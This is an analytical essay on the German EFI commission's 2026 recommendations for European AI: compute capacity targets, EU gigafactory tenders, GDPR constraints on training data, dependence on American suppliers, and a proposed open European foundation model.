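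The forecasting project behind Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts of electrical power at the start of 2026 and expects about 370 gigawatts by 2031. It gives Europe a share of roughly 5 per cent, counting the United Kingdom and Norway. CFG's *Special Compute Zones*, citing Epoch AI, has the same 5 per cent for the EU alone. With these numbers:

- World growth: 370 ÷ 30 ≈ 12.3-fold
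- EU growth for a 10 per cent share: 12.3 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 25-fold
- EU growth for a 15 per cent share: 12.3 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 37-fold
- EU capacity in 2031: 37 to 56 gigawatts, up from about 1.5

EU capacity would have to double roughly every year for five years. Based on the projects that companies and governments have announced, Europe 2031 expects almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. That figure again covers the wider Europe and assumes that most of the projects get built. Europe's share would then still be a little over 5 per cent. According to AI World, ten projects account for more than half of the planned capacity, so cancelling a few of them would reduce the total substantially.

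These estimates are rough. If the EU's share without its neighbours were 4 per cent, the required growth would be 31-fold to 46-fold. An older AI Futures Project forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030 would make it 29-fold to 44-fold. The starting point is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a power demand of just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, a third of Europe 2031's figure. Better data are becoming available. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a newer database that covered an estimated 44 per cent of world capacity by September 2026, far more than the data behind the commission's country comparison.

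A more basic problem is that the target includes all chips located in the EU, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A Microsoft data centre near Frankfurt would bring the EU closer to its 10 per cent target but leave it just as dependent on an American company. The centre would still have some value, because a foreign government may hesitate to cut off a region that hosts many of its own companies' machines.

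Building data centres in Germany is also slow and expensive. According to EFI, getting a grid connection takes up to seven years on average, longer than the target allows. Electricity can make up about half of running costs, and France and the Nordic countries have cheaper power and spare grid capacity. The commission asked for faster permits, larger grids and shorter depreciation periods for chips. Using old industrial sites that already have a strong grid connection may be the quickest way to avoid the wait.

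Large data centres take years to build. In August 2026 the retail group Schwarz announced one in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern for about 5.6 billion euros, which is to reach 240 megawatts by 2033 if the authorities approve it (Hesse 2026, *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*). The 2033 date is two years after the commission's deadline, and the EU would need about 150 centres of this size to reach the lower target.

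### Doubts about the gigafactories

The EU's main project in this field is the AI gigafactory, a computing centre with about 100,000 H100 equivalents. When the EFI wrote its report, the EU planned to have five, at three to five billion euros each. Public money would cover up to 35 per cent of the initial investment, and in return the operators would provide a corresponding share of the capacity free for public purposes.

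EFI had three doubts. First, the subsidy does not cover running costs. Chips last only three to five years, so an operator soon has to buy new ones, and the EU might have to choose between paying again and letting the centre close. Second, EFI feared that politicians would choose sites for political reasons and overlook electricity prices. Third, it asked who would use the centres. In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use much of the capacity, and Europe has no equivalent companies. Many European users would have little experience with AI and would need software and advice as well as chips.

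The commission therefore wanted the EU to build the gigafactories in stages and learn from the first ones, choose sites on economic grounds, and limit the period during which operators must provide free capacity. It also wanted monitoring of how heavily publicly funded centres are used and for what.

The European Commission opened the tender on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites at once. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase in sites to strong interest in an earlier round. The EU and its member states are to pay 10 billion of the total of about 30 billion euros, and private investors 20 billion. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, only about one billion was firmly committed then. The sites are supposed to be running by mid-2028, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven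 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports.

Stan writes that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. But meeting the commission's target would take a 25-fold increase, so private companies would have to build most of the rest without this subsidy.

Events in Germany since then support the doubt about users. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the Schwarz retail group, were among those competing for a site, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026) reports that Telekom's own centre in Munich was full soon after it opened, and that in November the company announced it would double the capacity for just under 250 million euros. Yet according to Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*, Telekom's chief executive,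 Timotheus Höttges, set conditions for taking part in the EU project because he thought the terms of the tender promised too little use of the capacity. A bidder has reasons to complain about terms during a tender, but Telekom was investing its own money in a centre with paying customers while hesitating over a much larger, subsidised one.

In December, Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos left a second German bidding consortium, led by the construction group Hochtief, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026).

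### Data and the GDPR

According to EFI, many experts consider the lack of data a bigger obstacle to European AI than the lack of computing capacity. American developers usually train large models on public web pages and accept the risk of lawsuits. In Europe, the GDPR restricts such training wherever the pages contain personal data, and lawyers disagree about whether developers may use Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The commission mentions German research teams that held back their foundation models for months because of such worries, then released them under a licence that excludes commercial use. It calls it almost absurd that American companies meanwhile sell models in Europe that were trained without following the GDPR.

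Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only if one of the regulation's legal grounds applies. The commission proposed reversing this rule for generative AI, so that companies could use personal data as long as they did not abuse it, though the commission did not define abuse.

The present law is less strict than this account suggests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepted in an opinion on AI models that a developer can rely on "legitimate interest", a ground that does not require consent. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram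 posts. The court ruled in an urgent procedure, so its decision did not settle the law for good.

These decisions do not resolve the uncertainty the commission complains about. Meta's legal department can manage a test that weighs interests case by case, but a university project with no lawyer will find it much harder. Clearer guidance or a precise legal ground for training would remedy that without going nearly as far as a general permission. A general permission would leave individuals to discover that someone had abused their data, often after a model had already been trained on it, when removal is difficult. It would also have to satisfy Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law.

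The American advantage does not come from the text of the GDPR either, since the law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Stricter enforcement against those companies would be another way to remove the advantage, though European customers might then lose access to some models.

The European Commission had already proposed changes in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. One part would ease the GDPR and other data laws. Another would make the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply once technical standards were complete, instead of on the planned date of 2 August 2026. EFI wanted the government to push for further simplification of the AI Act. It also quoted the lawyer Härting, who expected the exceptions for specially protected data, such as data on health or religion, to be so complicated that advisers would recommend avoiding such data altogether.

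Civil-society groups objected from the other side. The privacy organisation noyb argued that the Omnibus would give AI companies far too much freedom to use Europeans' data. EFI mentioned such criticism, including the charge that the Omnibus weakens fundamental rights, but did not answer it. This omission is important because EFI's own proposal goes further than the Omnibus.

The commission's advice on industrial data is easier to accept. A model that predicts machine failures may need records from several manufacturers, which don't want to show them to competitors. The commission suggested data trustees, who manage shared data for its owners, and techniques such as federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting parameters. In an April 2025 survey by the industry association Bitkom, 9 per cent of companies used shared data spaces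 and 40 per cent were considering it.

### From dependence to vulnerability

EFI concluded that Europe was open to blackmail, and so argued for digital sovereignty. Europe buys its AI chips, much of its cloud computing and nearly all of its most powerful models from abroad, and Nvidia alone supplies an estimated 80 per cent or more of the graphics processors used for AI. A foreign government can tell its companies to stop supplying Europe. The threat alone may be enough to make the EU soften its laws, which would limit its power to regulate in practice.

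Its examples vary in quality:

- **The International Criminal Court.** The commission wrote that Microsoft blocked the chief prosecutor's email account in May 2025 under pressure from the US government. Microsoft has said that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the official, who was under US sanctions. The two accounts differ on who cut him off. In both, an American sanction cost him his account.
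- **Nvidia's chips.** President Trump said in November 2025 that he wanted to keep the newest chip from being sold abroad. This was an intention, and the EU's gigafactory plans still count on American chips.
- **The US CLOUD Act.** This law lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe. As a standing legal power, it is the most solid example.
- **Grok.** The AI model of the American company xAI denied the Holocaust. That is a reason to regulate or avoid the model, but it says little about dependence, since Europeans can do without Grok.

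A better example came four months after the report, on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in October. Companies that had built products on these models had to switch or wait, and nothing in European law could have helped them. The models returned on 1 July, less than three weeks later, which suggests that a customer with a second supplier would have coped.

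Other countries also depend on Europe for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, using optics from Zeiss and lasers from TRUMPF, both German companies. The commission noted that Europe could use this position as leverage. This point deserves more weight than the commission gave it, because its own definition of sovereignty rules out only one-sided dependence.

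### An open European model

EFI asked the government to fund a private European partnership to develop an open-source foundation model. Because the model would be open source, no foreign government could withdraw a copy already on a company's computers. The EU and its member states would support the model permanently as anchor customers, buying enough of the service to give its developers a dependable income.

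The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. The release shows that a European company can publish a very large open model without the partnership the commission had in mind. This weakens the case for founding a new consortium and strengthens the case for the other half of the proposal, since the state could buy services based on existing models. Neither option would end the dependence on American chips, and a model of this size is not necessarily as good as the leading American ones.

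The role of anchor customer raises the legal question of whether a public authority may deliberately prefer European suppliers. A separate government commission on competition and AI also recommended that public bodies act as anchor customers for European AI infrastructure. heise online's *Commission Competition and AI* describes this as a major political dispute and reports that a consortium around Google had filed a complaint over the award of a contract for a secure administrative cloud. At the same event, Rolf Schumann, co-head of Schwarz Digits, said that the contest over large language models was already lost and that Germany's chance lay in the next wave, such as models that understand the laws of physics.

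A guaranteed buyer can also make a supplier complacent. EFI recognised this risk in its advice on public administration, where it wanted European suppliers to be supported but not protected from competition. It did not explain how to prevent complacency in the foundation model's supplier, which would have a permanent customer. Fixed-term contracts with open comparisons of performance would be one way.

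### Research, start-ups, the 28th regime and public administration

For research, the commission wanted Germany and its partners to work on models that could bring the next fundamental breakthrough, and on models that use less energy. This may not be enough. According to the commission's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models* (2026), about 90 per cent of the patent citations of German AI publications come from applicants outside Germany. A high share is to be expected, since most AI patents come from abroad, but it suggests that the profits from a German breakthrough could easily go to other countries.

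To help start-ups expand across the EU, the commission backed the 28th regime. The English summary of EFI's *Report on Research, Innovation and Technological Performance in Germany* (2026) recommends a regulation, which would apply directly, because 27 parliaments would each implement a directive slightly differently. If the EU could not agree, the commission wanted a smaller group of countries, or just France and Germany, to go ahead. That would be quicker but would leave some fragmentation. Including tax in the regime would add another obstacle because EU tax laws require unanimity.

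The commission also criticised the tax on employee shares. Someone who changes jobs, or who has held the shares for 15 years, may owe tax on them without having received any money. Start-ups often cannot pay high salaries, so this tax rule makes it harder for them to hire. The commission wanted a more thorough reform than the one in 2023. It also wanted start-ups to get more public contracts through direct awards of up to 100,000 euros.

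For public administration, EFI supported the Deutschland-Stack, a planned common platform for digital services, and wanted it to be modular so that authorities could replace individual parts. It was sceptical of "OpenAI for Germany", a partnership in which SAP and OpenAI offer AI to public authorities through the Delos Cloud. Delos runs on Microsoft technology, so American authorities might gain access to data even though the servers are in Europe.

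### Nothing on dangerous abilities

None of the AI recommendations covers testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, or keeping AI systems under human control. This is partly because the commission's mandate centres on how well the German innovation system performs. EU law also already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks.

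But the mandate does not rule the subject out, since the founding decision also covers assessments of questions of particular importance. The AI chapter discusses cybersecurity, police software and the military advantages of powerful models. It also mentions forecasts that general AI, which could match people in any cognitive task, will arrive around 2040 or earlier. Two of the recommendations directly affect safety. The commission wanted a simpler AI Act but did not say which testing duties should remain, and it wanted an open foundation model but set no safety conditions for its release. In 2024 it had at least asked for programmes to make open models more secure.

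### Reactions and later policy

The governing SPD took the report as praise. Its research spokesman, Holger Mann, said in the SPD-Fraktion's *EFI-Gutachten 2026* (2026) that the High-Tech Agenda had set the right course. This is a generous reading of a report that places Germany behind in AI. Mann was careful about the most expensive idea, saying that the open foundation model and the state's role as anchor customer should be debated. He also wanted the research data law to follow soon, which the commission had been requesting since 2024 and the government had still not delivered.

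Holger Hanselka, president of the research organisation Fraunhofer, supported the report and wanted to go further in places. He asked for more public institutions, such as the German Digital Library, to be legally required to share data, and for public computing centres to give AI training higher priority. Fraunhofer develops AI models itself and would benefit from both changes.

Much of what the government and the EU did in 2026 matches the commission's advice, but the main projects were under way before the report came out in February:

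| Measure | Already under way since | Matching advice |
|---|---|---|
| Franco-German dialogue on industrial AI | January 2025 | Franco-German leadership |
| High-Tech Agenda, with about €1.5 billion for AI | July 2025 | Support for research and use |
| Industrial AI project of 13 EU countries, with €1 billion from Germany | November 2025 | European foundation models |
| Digital Omnibus | November 2025 | Simpler digital laws |
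| EU funding rules for gigafactories | December 2025 | More computing capacity |

According to Fraunhofer's *Franco-German AI Executives' Dialogue* (2026), the dialogue gave its final report to the French and German governments in April 2026, but more than a hundred companies and research organisations had already been working on it for over a year.

The EFI idea most likely to have had real influence is that the state should act as an anchor customer. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, argued for it when he received the competition commission's recommendations. It is unclear whether EFI deserves the credit, because that commission had reached the same view and its co-chair, the competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun, is one of the experts EFI thanked in its 2026 report.
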